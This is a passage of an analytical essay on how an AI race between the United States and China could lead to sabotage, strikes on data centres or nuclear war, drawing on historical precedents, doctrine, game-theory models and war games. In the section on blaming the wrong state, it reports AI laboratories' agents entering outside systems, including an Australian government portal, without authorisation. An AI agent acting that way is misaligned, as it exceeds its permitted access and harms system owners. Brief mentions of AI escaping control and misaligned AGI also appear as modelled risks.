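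The bombing did a great deal of damage but did not settle whether Iran could still build a bomb. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* reports that Iran lost its only plants for milling uranium ore and for converting uranium into gas, along with many of its roughly 18,000 working centrifuges. But the IAEA believes that much of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium survives under the rubble at Isfahan. With further enrichment, it could supply nine or ten bombs. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that by November the agency still had no access to this material, and that Iran would not allow inspections to resume while the United States threatened it. The attackers now know less about parts of the programme than before the bombing.

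### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

Fuhrmann's survey includes several other plans. The table lists the main obstacle to each, although leaders usually had more than one reason to hold back.

| Who considered attacking | Target | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1967 | Israel's Dimona reactor | Israel attacked first and destroyed Egypt's air force |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | A South African enrichment plant | The United States would not help |
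| Libya, 1981 | Dimona | Iraq and the Soviet Union were not interested |
| India, 1982 to 1987 | Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant | Fear of international condemnation, among other reasons |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea's nuclear sites | A diplomatic agreement, and the likely cost of a war |

India came especially close. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans for a strike but called it off at the last minute. William Perry, the American defence secretary in 1994, later wrote that his government had been prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea.

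### What systematic studies have found

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that had no nuclear weapons. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, the target was highly authoritarian, or the two states' foreign policies diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers, contrary to what many scholars had assumed.

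The link with past fighting is the best supported of these. In the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated its effect at 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which puts it almost three standard errors from zero. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures. This rules out a calculation error but does not show that the cases were well chosen.

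These results suggest that cost alone does not rule out a preventive war between the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter attackers was not nuclear. The study therefore offers little guidance on how leaders would react if they could lose their own cities.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to build weapons, whereas some theories of preventive war treat shifts as something that happens to states, as when one economy grows faster than another. If a rival can see that decision, its threat to attack should deter the investment and so avoid war. If the rival cannot see it, a state may gamble on finishing the weapon in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and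 Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had no active nuclear programme, but the Bush administration could not be sure of that and thought the war would be cheap.

A state's threat of preventive war deters a rival only if war would harm the state less than accepting the shift in power. This is rarely true against a nuclear-armed rival, so a government that sees one building a new weapon will usually have to accept it. AI might be an exception if leaders think the shift would be enormous.

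*Peaceful Uncertainty* considers a different kind of doubt, about how power will shift. Most models assume that states know this, but real governments have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. When a model includes that uncertainty, shifts in power still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. The two results are compatible, because leaders who doubt that AI would change the balance of power have a reason to wait, while leaders who are sure it would, but do not know whether a rival is secretly building it, have a reason to attack on suspicion.

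### How often declining powers fight

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the states most likely to start major wars are dominant military powers that expect a steep decline they cannot prevent. He thinks Germany went to war in 1914 and 1939 largely because its leaders feared Russia's growth. He also thinks that when there are only two great powers, the weaker one may start a war if it is declining. He argues that during the Cold War, fear of decline led the superpowers to take steps that risked a war neither wanted, including over Cuba.

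Copeland's theory suggests that the United States, as well as China, might attack to prevent a shift in power caused by AI. If China seemed about to overtake it, the United States would be a dominant power facing a steep decline, like Copeland's typical attacker. A lagging China fits less clearly because it has not yet had dominance to lose, though it might qualify if the world now has only two great powers.

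Richard Ned Lebow reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), published when some American strategists were warning that the Soviet Union would exploit a temporary ability to destroy American land-based missiles. He examined earlier cases in which a state had a military advantage that would not last, and found that leaders rarely went to war to use it. Germany had such an advantage in 1905, when France's ally Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany did not attack France then, and its position was worse when it went to war nine years later.

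Copeland starts with major wars and asks who began them and why, while Lebow starts with opportunities to attack and asks how often leaders took them. Fear of decline could be a cause of most major wars even if most declining states never start one. Lebow's question is more useful for estimating yearly risk, because nobody knows in advance which fears will end in war.

### Attacks on nuclear-armed rivals

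Four of the cases above involve fear of a nuclear-armed rival's growing strength: the Soviet Union between 1949 and 1954, Soviet missiles in Cuba, China in 1969 and American missile defence in the 1980s. None led to an open attack, but four cases are too few to show that the risk is small. If each had carried a one-in-six chance of an attack, there would still have been a nearly 50% chance of no attack in any of them.

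There are a few partial exceptions. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, when Israel already had nuclear weapons, but it did so during a war and missed. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian bombers, some of them able to carry nuclear weapons, but it was trying to protect its cities from those bombers rather than prevent a future shift in power. Still, Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so leaders may now think attacks on a nuclear power's territory are less dangerous than they once believed.

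The most relevant exception is a secret US campaign that the New York Times reported in 2017. According to the newspaper, President Obama ordered more cyber and electronic attacks in 2014 on the missile programme of North Korea, which had tested its first nuclear device in 2006. He hoped to sabotage test launches. Many of the missiles later failed, though bad engineering may explain that. If the report is accurate, the United States attacked a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme in peacetime, and North Korea did not start a war over it.

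### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Some differences suggest that AI would be more dangerous than these precedents. American leaders who let the Soviet Union and China build nuclear weapons expected to keep a working deterrent, but leaders who feared superintelligence would expect to lose theirs. Events could also move much faster with AI. Eisenhower had more than a year to change his mind, and six months passed between the first border clash of 1969 and the meeting at Beijing airport.

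The balance of strength in an AI race would also differ from that in most past cases. Israel and the United States attacked countries that could not do comparable damage in return, and the governments that considered attacking the Soviet Union and China were stronger than their rivals. In an AI race, the state with the most reason to attack would probably be the one behind. Soviet leaders in the 1980s were in roughly that position and chose countermeasures and negotiation.

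Other differences make an attack on AI less attractive. Iraq and Syria each had one reactor that mattered most, so a single raid could set them back. The largest data centres are similar targets, but a trained model, unlike uranium, can have copies elsewhere. Months of bombing in Iran left its most valuable material buried in a known place, but after an attack on a data centre, copies of the model might survive in unknown places.

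Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear comparison also object that AI is hard to detect, has uses throughout the economy and is developed largely by private companies. If Debs and Monteiro are right, poor visibility makes attacks on suspicion more likely, so the difficulty of targeting a hidden programme is less reassuring.

Civilian use would not give much protection either. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power station during their war in the 1980s, and Israel destroyed a reactor that inspectors were monitoring. Attacking data centres that serve banks and hospitals as well as AI research would have worse consequences, because far more people depend on them. But those services would not reassure a rival convinced that the same buildings were producing a decisive weapon.

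Past cases also suggest when the danger might end. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria before either had a bomb, and American interest in attacking China faded after China's first test, which fits the argument for a peak. But some American officers still wanted to attack the Soviet Union five years after its first test, and Soviet leaders threatened China five years after China's, because both arsenals were still small enough to tempt an attacker. With AI, the danger might end once rivals can no longer undo a lead by force, which could happen well before or well after the first superintelligence.

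## How a clash over AI could become a nuclear war

A government that attacked a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects would not start a nuclear war straight away. The victim would first have to decide who was responsible and retaliate by force. The fighting would then have to grow into a conventional war, and one side would have to use nuclear weapons. The earlier formula for choosing between attacking and waiting hides all these steps in one number, e, the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war. It can be split into

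e = k × r × w × n

where k is the chance that the victim blames a foreign state, r the chance that it then retaliates by force, w the chance that retaliation grows into a conventional war, and n the chance that someone uses nuclear weapons in that war.

| Step | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Blame (k) | Missiles or drones did the damage, or the states are already in a crisis | The damage looks like a software fault |
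| Retaliation (r) | People died, or the target was on the victim's own soil | Nobody died and the victim can keep the attack quiet |
| Conventional war (w) | Both sides have forces ready near each other | Leaders are talking and neither has promised its public revenge |
| Nuclear use (n) | One side is losing something vital or fears for its nuclear forces | Both arsenals are safe and the war's aims are limited |

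Suppose the victim of a missile strike on its data centres is certain who fired, and the other three chances are 90%, 60% and 10%. Then e is 5.4%, compared with 20% in the earlier illustration. But with this lower e and the other earlier figures unchanged, leaders would order the strike once they thought domination was more than 16% likely, rather than 60%, so attacks would probably be more common.

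Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly at least four times: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999, 2019 and 2025. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days, and India hit several Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire. Nobody used nuclear weapons in any of these conflicts, but four cases are too few to rule out a 10% chance of nuclear use in each. The aims in these conflicts were also limited, whereas a state that bombed data centres because it feared domination would think its survival was at stake.

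### A deliberate strike on data centres

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on American or allied civilians and infrastructure, and on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review also left room for nuclear first use after such an attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal review because the 2018 policy was very good.

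In November 2024, Vladimir Putin approved a revised doctrine that allows Russia to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Russia may also use them if an enemy attacks sites its nuclear forces need to retaliate, or if it has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones are crossing its border.

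In a 2019 white paper, China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs*, 2026). American officials doubt that the promise would hold. The Pentagon has said in its annual reports on the Chinese armed forces that China would probably consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command systems.

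None of these documents mentions AI data centres. A raid on one commercial data centre would probably not meet any of the three countries' conditions for using nuclear weapons, although a campaign that shut down banks, hospitals and military networks might meet the American one. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), nobody knows where states would draw the line, but it will probably depend on how heavily their armed forces rely on AI.

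The method of attack could matter more than the target. Hundreds of American cruise missiles crossing Russia's border would meet the conditions for nuclear use in Russian doctrine whatever they were aimed at, and radar operators cannot see what kind of warhead a missile carries. The largest cluster of American data centres is in northern Virginia, about 50 km from the White House, so missiles heading for it would look like an attack on the capital. OpenAI's huge site at Abilene, Texas, is near an air base that the US Air Force has chosen for its new nuclear-capable bombers. Smuggled drones would cause less alarm among radar operators, but the victim might wonder what else the attacker had smuggled in.

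Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI calls these strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, the shared computers that companies and governments rent.

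Iran's Revolutionary Guard said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain*. The article also reports that the attacks disrupted more than 109 of Amazon's services and several large banks. But AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) found that the effects stayed local because other data centres can usually take over the work. Drones disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March. In July the Guard claimed to have destroyed it with cruise missiles, but Altawell's *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation.

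Iran's data centres also came under attack. The Jerusalem Post reported a strike on one belonging to Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of much of Iran's military. In April, Iranian state media said an Israeli-US strike had damaged the data centre at Sharif University that supports the country's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The Sharif strike is the closest any country has come to bombing a rival's AI project, though Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure inside Iranian universities.

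These attacks are weak evidence about what would follow a strike on American or Chinese soil. Every site was in a country without nuclear weapons, and the two sides were already at war, so nobody can tell how much retaliation the attacks on data centres alone would have provoked. Still, they make further attacks on data centres easier to imagine, and RUSI expects other states to follow Iran's example. A state that wanted to slow American AI might start with American companies' sites in the Gulf, where an attack would be less likely to provoke severe retaliation than one on Virginia.

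### When sabotage looks like an attack on nuclear forces

RUSI thinks Iran probably didn't know whether the buildings it hit were doing military work. Cloud companies keep their customer lists private and can move work between sites. Maven, an American military targeting system, runs on Amazon's cloud. A state that sabotaged a data centre might therefore damage military systems without meaning to.

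James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the term entanglement for the overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear military systems. His *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) points out that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and that some communications satellites carry orders to both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, China or Russia would have good reasons to attack these satellites, such as helping their own conventional missiles get past American defences. American leaders might think the attack was preparation for a nuclear strike. They might also fear that they would soon be unable to find and destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, and feel pressure to act while they still could.

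In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), Acton describes three ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under cyberattack. It might mistake spying for sabotage, because both begin with breaking into a system and the victim may not know what the intruder's code is for. Malware aimed at a non-nuclear military system might spread to a nuclear one. Or the victim might blame the wrong state for a third party's operation.

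Sabotage of AI projects could cause all three mistakes, but Acton's argument is mainly about attacks on military systems during a war, and AI laboratories have few known links to nuclear command. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects from China's armed forces, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The American and Chinese governments have agreed that people must make those decisions. A connection through shared suppliers is more likely, because companies that train leading AI models also sell software and computing power to armed forces.

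Some made-up figures show how much this connection could matter. Suppose malware ruins a training run at a laboratory with no military role. If k, r, w and n are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the chance of nuclear war is about 0.24%. If the same malware turned up in systems that nuclear forces also used, the victim would investigate harder and fear more. If that raised the figures to 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, the chance of nuclear war would be 3.6%, 15 times as high. The saboteur might not know in advance which case it would face.

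Time pressure would make such a mistake harder to correct. AI Frontiers' commentary says leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of incoming missiles and decide what to do, and that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, could cut this to less than ten. It also says that people under stress tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. But malware in a laboratory would not impose this deadline unless a missile warning arrived as well, and even then a state whose nuclear-armed submarines would survive an attack could wait.

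Timing also affects how leaders would interpret a cyber intrusion. *Against racing to AGI* argues that as AI makes nuclear weapons easier to find, nuclear powers will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Officials who found foreign code in a military network in 2020 would probably have suspected spying. Officials who found similar code just after learning that a rival's AI was improving fast might suspect the first stage of a disarming strike.

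### Blaming the wrong state

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of Pentagon computers. Officials suspected Iraq, partly because some of the traffic came through the Gulf. Investigators soon traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker who had coached them.

In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, entered outside systems without authorisation, including an Australian government portal. There is no public sign that any government mistook these events for a foreign attack, but the circumstances suggest that one could. The victim might correctly trace an intrusion to another country but wrongly assume that country's government had ordered it. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect Washington. Chinese officials who found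 an American laboratory's agent inside a government network would have much more reason, and might not believe the laboratory's claim that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

A third party could also cause confusion on purpose. When Russian hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, they left traces in their malware that pointed to North Korea. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI-made disinformation could make an attacker harder to identify. Leaders can be fooled too, and AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online.

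An intrusion that destroys nothing is unlikely to lead to war on its own. After Russian spies got into American government networks through the software company SolarWinds in 2020, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Blaming the wrong country for an intrusion would be much more dangerous during a crisis, as it might have been in 1998 if Iraq, which the United States was preparing to bomb, had had nuclear weapons.

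### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would skip the early steps in the chain, because the United States and China might already be fighting a conventional war before anyone attacked a data centre. Taiwan's share of the most advanced chipmaking is falling but still large. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips below 10 nanometres, which include the best AI chips. In 2024 they estimated that its share had been 69% in 2022 and forecast that it would fall to 47% by 2032, when the United States would have more than a quarter.

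Believing that AGI is imminent would give a state little extra reason to seize the factories, because an invader would struggle to restart them within a year or two, even if they survived the fighting. They depend on Dutch machines, foreign chemicals and thousands of specialised engineers.

Denying the chips to the United States is a more plausible motive for attacking Taiwan. Suppose an American company's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and all its new chips come from Taiwan. After one year without new chips, the company would have half the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years a quarter. A Chinese government that expected AGI in three or four years could therefore gain a great deal from an attack, but one that expected it within months would gain almost nothing, because the chips needed to build it would already be running. The incentive to attack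 Taiwan may therefore be strongest early in the approach, and the incentive to attack data centres strongest near its end.

China would lose chips as well, which gives it a reason for restraint. American export controls weaken that reason, and so do Chinese regulators when they discourage purchases from Nvidia. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that the United States and Taiwan threaten to destroy the island's chip factories if China invades, so that conquest would not be worthwhile. That threat would do little to deter a Chinese government whose main aim was to keep the chips from America.

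American leaders who thought AI would decide the balance of power would also care more about defending Taiwan. This would undermine the assumption in current American planning that US interests in regional crises are limited. Colby wants limited nuclear options that match these "non-existential" interests, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). A president who believed Taiwan's factories would determine which country dominated the other might not see defending Taiwan as a limited interest.

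Pentagon planning suggests how such a war might turn nuclear. Colby told a conference in August that he worried more about a regional conventional war escalating after local nuclear use than about a mass attack on the United States (Breaking Defense, 2026). A Pentagon review of nuclear planning is meant to give the president more options for using nuclear weapons locally, though bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* describes it as internal planning rather than adopted policy. Newsbomb's *Washington Times*, a Greek summary of that paper's reporting, says one aim is to stop China from thinking the United States would hesitate to respond if China used nuclear weapons on the battlefield while invading Taiwan.

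The entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems would add to the danger. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so American strikes on launchers that threatened ships near Taiwan might also destroy part of China's nuclear force. China would have reason to attack the satellites Acton describes. Each side could mistake the other's efforts to win the conventional war for preparations for a nuclear attack.

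### Which dangers depend on belief in AGI

| Route to nuclear war | Does it need leaders who think AGI is near and decisive? | When it is most dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on data centres | Yes in peacetime; no during a war | Late in the approach |
| Sabotage mistaken for an attack on nuclear forces | Someone must have a reason to sabotage, but ordinary rivalry may be enough | During a crisis, or when leaders already fear a disarming strike |
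| Blame for the wrong state | No | During any crisis, and more often as AI agents spread |
| War over Taiwan | No, but belief raises the stakes | While Taiwan still makes most of the best chips |

Only a peacetime strike on data centres clearly requires leaders to be convinced that AGI would be decisive. Such strikes would also have to be fairly common to add as much nuclear risk as a small rise in the chance of war over Taiwan. If n, the chance that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan turns nuclear, is 10%, raising the yearly chance of that war from 1% to 2% adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of nuclear war. Missile strikes on data centres, each with a 5.4% chance of escalating to nuclear war, would add as much only if their yearly chance were about 1.9%. That seems high for late 2026, when no government clearly treats AGI as a decisive prize.

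For now, AI therefore probably adds to nuclear risk mainly through Taiwan and through mistakes. Neither risk would necessarily fall when transformative AI arrived. Mistakes could become more common as states relied more on AI agents, and the danger over Taiwan would depend partly on how quickly other countries built chip factories. Belief in AGI could still add a peak in risk, because frightened governments would sabotage each other more often and be more suspicious of each other's actions.

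## What formal models and war games of the race show

Each path to nuclear war in the previous section begins with decisions by governments, such as whether to race, sabotage or attack. Researchers study these decisions with mathematical models and with role-playing games in which people act as governments and AI companies. Most of this work concerns racing or sabotage rather than nuclear war, so it is better evidence about why leaders might want to use force than about whether they would risk nuclear war to do so.

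### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the idea to two countries that simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risk.

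Exactly one country gets AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers disasters such as an AI escaping control, terrorists misusing it, or conflict between great powers.

Suppose A is 12, B is 2, x is 0.2 and c is 1. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the American payoff first.

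| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps to the baseline** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **United States accelerates** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither country would want to change alone. If China keeps to the baseline, the United States gets 7 by doing the same and 9 by accelerating. If China accelerates, the United States gets 3 by keeping to the baseline and 6 by accelerating. The United States therefore does better by accelerating whatever China does, and the same is true for China. In equilibrium both accelerate and get 6 each, although each would get 7 if both kept to the baseline.

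If c rises to 5, every payoff falls by 4 except those for joint restraint. Joint restraint becomes an equilibrium, because a country that breaks ranks gets 5 instead of the 7 it would get by holding back. This happens whenever c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 3 here. But joint acceleration is still an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets −1 instead of the 2 it would get by accelerating. With these payoffs, a government should hold back only if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will do the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress the need for ways to verify restraint.

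Because c includes conflict between great powers, more fear of war makes restraint easier in this model. People who argue for a peak expect nearly the opposite, that fear of a rival's AI will drive a government to war. The model cannot produce that result because it treats war as a harm to both countries and gives neither the option to attack. The model also assumes that the two countries are equally strong. With c at 1, a country so far behind that it had only a 10% chance of coming first even if it accelerated would get 2 from racing rather than 6, so it would have much more reason to consider force.

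Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose every round until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. In one version, each country holds back until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose a round without AGI is worth 1 to each country if both hold back and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these values and the payoffs in the table, restraint lasts only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about a third. When AGI is close, a country that accelerates first may win before its rival can punish it by accelerating too.

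This gives some support to the idea that cooperation becomes harder late in the approach. But the model assumes a constant chance of transformative AI arriving, and leaders who expected that chance to rise might abandon restraint well before it did.

### Sabotage as the ordinary choice

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the United States and China a more hostile option, sabotage. In the simplest of his games, which the two countries play once, both economies grow faster if the countries cooperate than if they sabotage each other. But the game is another prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

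Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated rounds, and strikes he calls preemptive. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the relationship less stable. The prospects improve only when he includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. These risks could give both countries a reason to cooperate in keeping AGI from spreading.

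Root finds that repetition makes matters worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can help. Repetition usually helps when players care about the future and do not know which round will be the last. If they do know, each expects the other to cheat in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Governments that thought they knew when AGI would arrive would be closer to this second case.

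In the equilibrium of Root's simplest game, both states carry out their threats of sabotage. This is discouraging for supporters of MAIM, who hope that states will rarely need to do so. The result assumes that a state gains more from sabotage than it loses. If it usually lost more from the victim's retaliation, sabotage would no longer be a dominant strategy (the better choice whatever the rival does). Covert malware might satisfy Root's assumption, but missile strikes on a nuclear power probably would not.

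### A disaster that does not deter

David Tan, a finance researcher, models a later stage, when the rival is already racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players each choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but if the AGI is misaligned, both suffer the same ruin.

In a simplified example, the prize is worth 10, deploying reduces a player's payoff by 1, and deployment brings a 30% chance of a disaster that reduces each player's payoff by 100. A player that deploys first can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 − 1, which is −24. A player that waits lets its rival deploy and can expect −30. Deploying is better by 6, although both players would be better off, at 0, if neither deployed. If the disaster reduces each payoff by 1,000 instead, the figures become −294 and −300, and deploying is still better by 6. The expected loss from disaster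 cancels out because it is the same whether a player deploys or waits.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a loss. This region grows as the possible disaster gets worse. In the example, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above about 44 when the loss from ruin is 100, or above 430 when the loss is 1,000. In both cases, competition makes the players deploy for any prize above about 1.4.

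The same cancellation occurs in the payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma model. In the column where China accelerates, a higher c lowers both American payoffs equally, so it gives the United States no reason to hold back. Tan therefore largely agrees with Abraham and colleagues about a race that has already begun, but they disagree about whether the players can still avoid starting one.

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting protects a state, so a larger disaster is a stronger reason to wait. Tan models a disaster caused by misaligned AI rather than nuclear war, so his result does not show that leaders would ignore the cost of a nuclear war. They would ignore it only if they thought nuclear war was equally likely whether or not they attacked. A government already in a severe crisis might partly discount that cost. If it put the chance of nuclear war at 10% if it waited and 15% if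 it attacked, only the extra five points would count against attacking.

Tan also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it. If leaders trusted their own engineers more than their rival's, fear of disaster would give them another reason to hurry. If they trusted the rival's more, it would give them a reason to wait. Fearon disputes Tan's other main assumption, that the loser gets almost nothing. Without that assumption, a player would have much more to gain from waiting.

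Tan expects that AI accidents too small to threaten everyone would not stop the race, because the prize would be as large as before. If so, a worried government could not count on an accident to make the front-runner stop. He proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AGI pay for the damage, so that the cost no longer falls equally on both sides, or guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

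Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the race to advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt helped test the first version in 2017. Four teams usually play: the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort, and can keep some choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

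*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Players included students, academics, and staff of think tanks, insurers and AI companies, and at least 39 games had some players with expert knowledge of AI. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. The published breakdown lists no government or military groups, although it includes three games labelled "other".

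In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the front-runner from getting the most advanced AI in the game. A typical example was a cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet's research. Some attacks were physical, and China was more likely to launch a physical attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its leading chip factories, mainly to gain computing power. Players used nuclear weapons in "a few games".

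Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact counts for these attacks. They write in their summary that losing sides "often" use military action, while Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments falling behind "sometimes" do. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. If "a few" means three games, players used nuclear weapons in 7% of them. Even if the 43 games were a fair sample, the underlying rate could be between about 1.5% and 19%.

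The timing of the attacks fits the case for a peak. Military force seldom mattered much until the last stage of a game, when one side was about to deploy the most advanced AI, and earlier uses of force were mostly over Taiwan. But the game ends soon after that deployment, with a dice roll that decides whether the AI is safe, so the exercise cannot show whether the danger would fall over the following decade. Players also have less reason to protect their reputations or their forces when they know a session is nearly over, which probably makes any game more violent towards the end.

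Some war game results match the models. Facilitators almost always offered teams the chance to delay deploying the most advanced AI over safety concerns, and no team accepted, as Tan's theory would predict. In the few games where the sides agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, at least one side usually chose to cheat when the facilitator secretly asked whether it would comply.

In these games, several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, which is another result that contradicts the models. Abraham and colleagues assume that only one country gets AGI, and Tan assumes that the second gets almost nothing. Theft helps explain these ties, since stealing a rival's models or research secrets was among the most common actions. A government that expects to catch up through theft has less reason to bomb a rival. However, a successful theft in the final turn often made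 the situation less stable, because the leading side suddenly lost its lead.

The facilitators say the exercise has made them much more worried about war over AI. They came to think that a prior agreement protecting each state's independence was essential, because without one the losing side felt justified in attacking. They say they do not know what would stop the winner from breaking the agreement, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

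### RAND's exercises for American policymakers

In RAND's published exercise, the United States is the frightened state. Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times, with participants advising the president under a simulated national security adviser. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support.

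Some options could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants took these options more seriously if they thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese AI or speed up American AI. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

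This supports one part of the case for a peak, the claim that belief in a decisive prize makes people more willing to take risks with a nuclear-armed rival. The published findings do not include the number of participants who favoured force, if any did. Participants gave advice only from the American side, so no Chinese team could retaliate.

The exercise is one of hundreds of simulations that RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run. Rich Girven, writing for the centre, describes them as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty. The Two Moonshots report was the first in a planned series.

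### How far games can stand in for nuclear retaliation

Players in these exercises attacked rival AI projects fairly often, whereas no government since 1945 has openly attacked a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to stop it from growing stronger. Advanced AI may frighten people more than earlier weapons did, but players also don't face the destruction that a real leader would risk by starting a nuclear war. The absence of that risk probably affects players' decisions about sabotage less, because real governments also use sabotage when they think they can get away with it.

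The rules also limit what a game can show about deterrence. When a player in Intelligence Rising attacks, the facilitator and the dice largely decide whether the attack works and how far it escalates. Attacking looks low-risk if the facilitator thinks nuclear powers would avoid escalation, and suicidal if not. The outcome can therefore reflect the facilitator's view of nuclear strategy more than the players' willingness to risk war.

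Games can also understate the danger. Players in the same room can clear up a misunderstanding in minutes, but governments in a crisis might not be able to. Games don't include faulty warning satellites or malware that spreads by accident into a nuclear command system unless the organisers add them. Leaders might also be exhausted after days of crisis, while most players are fresh.

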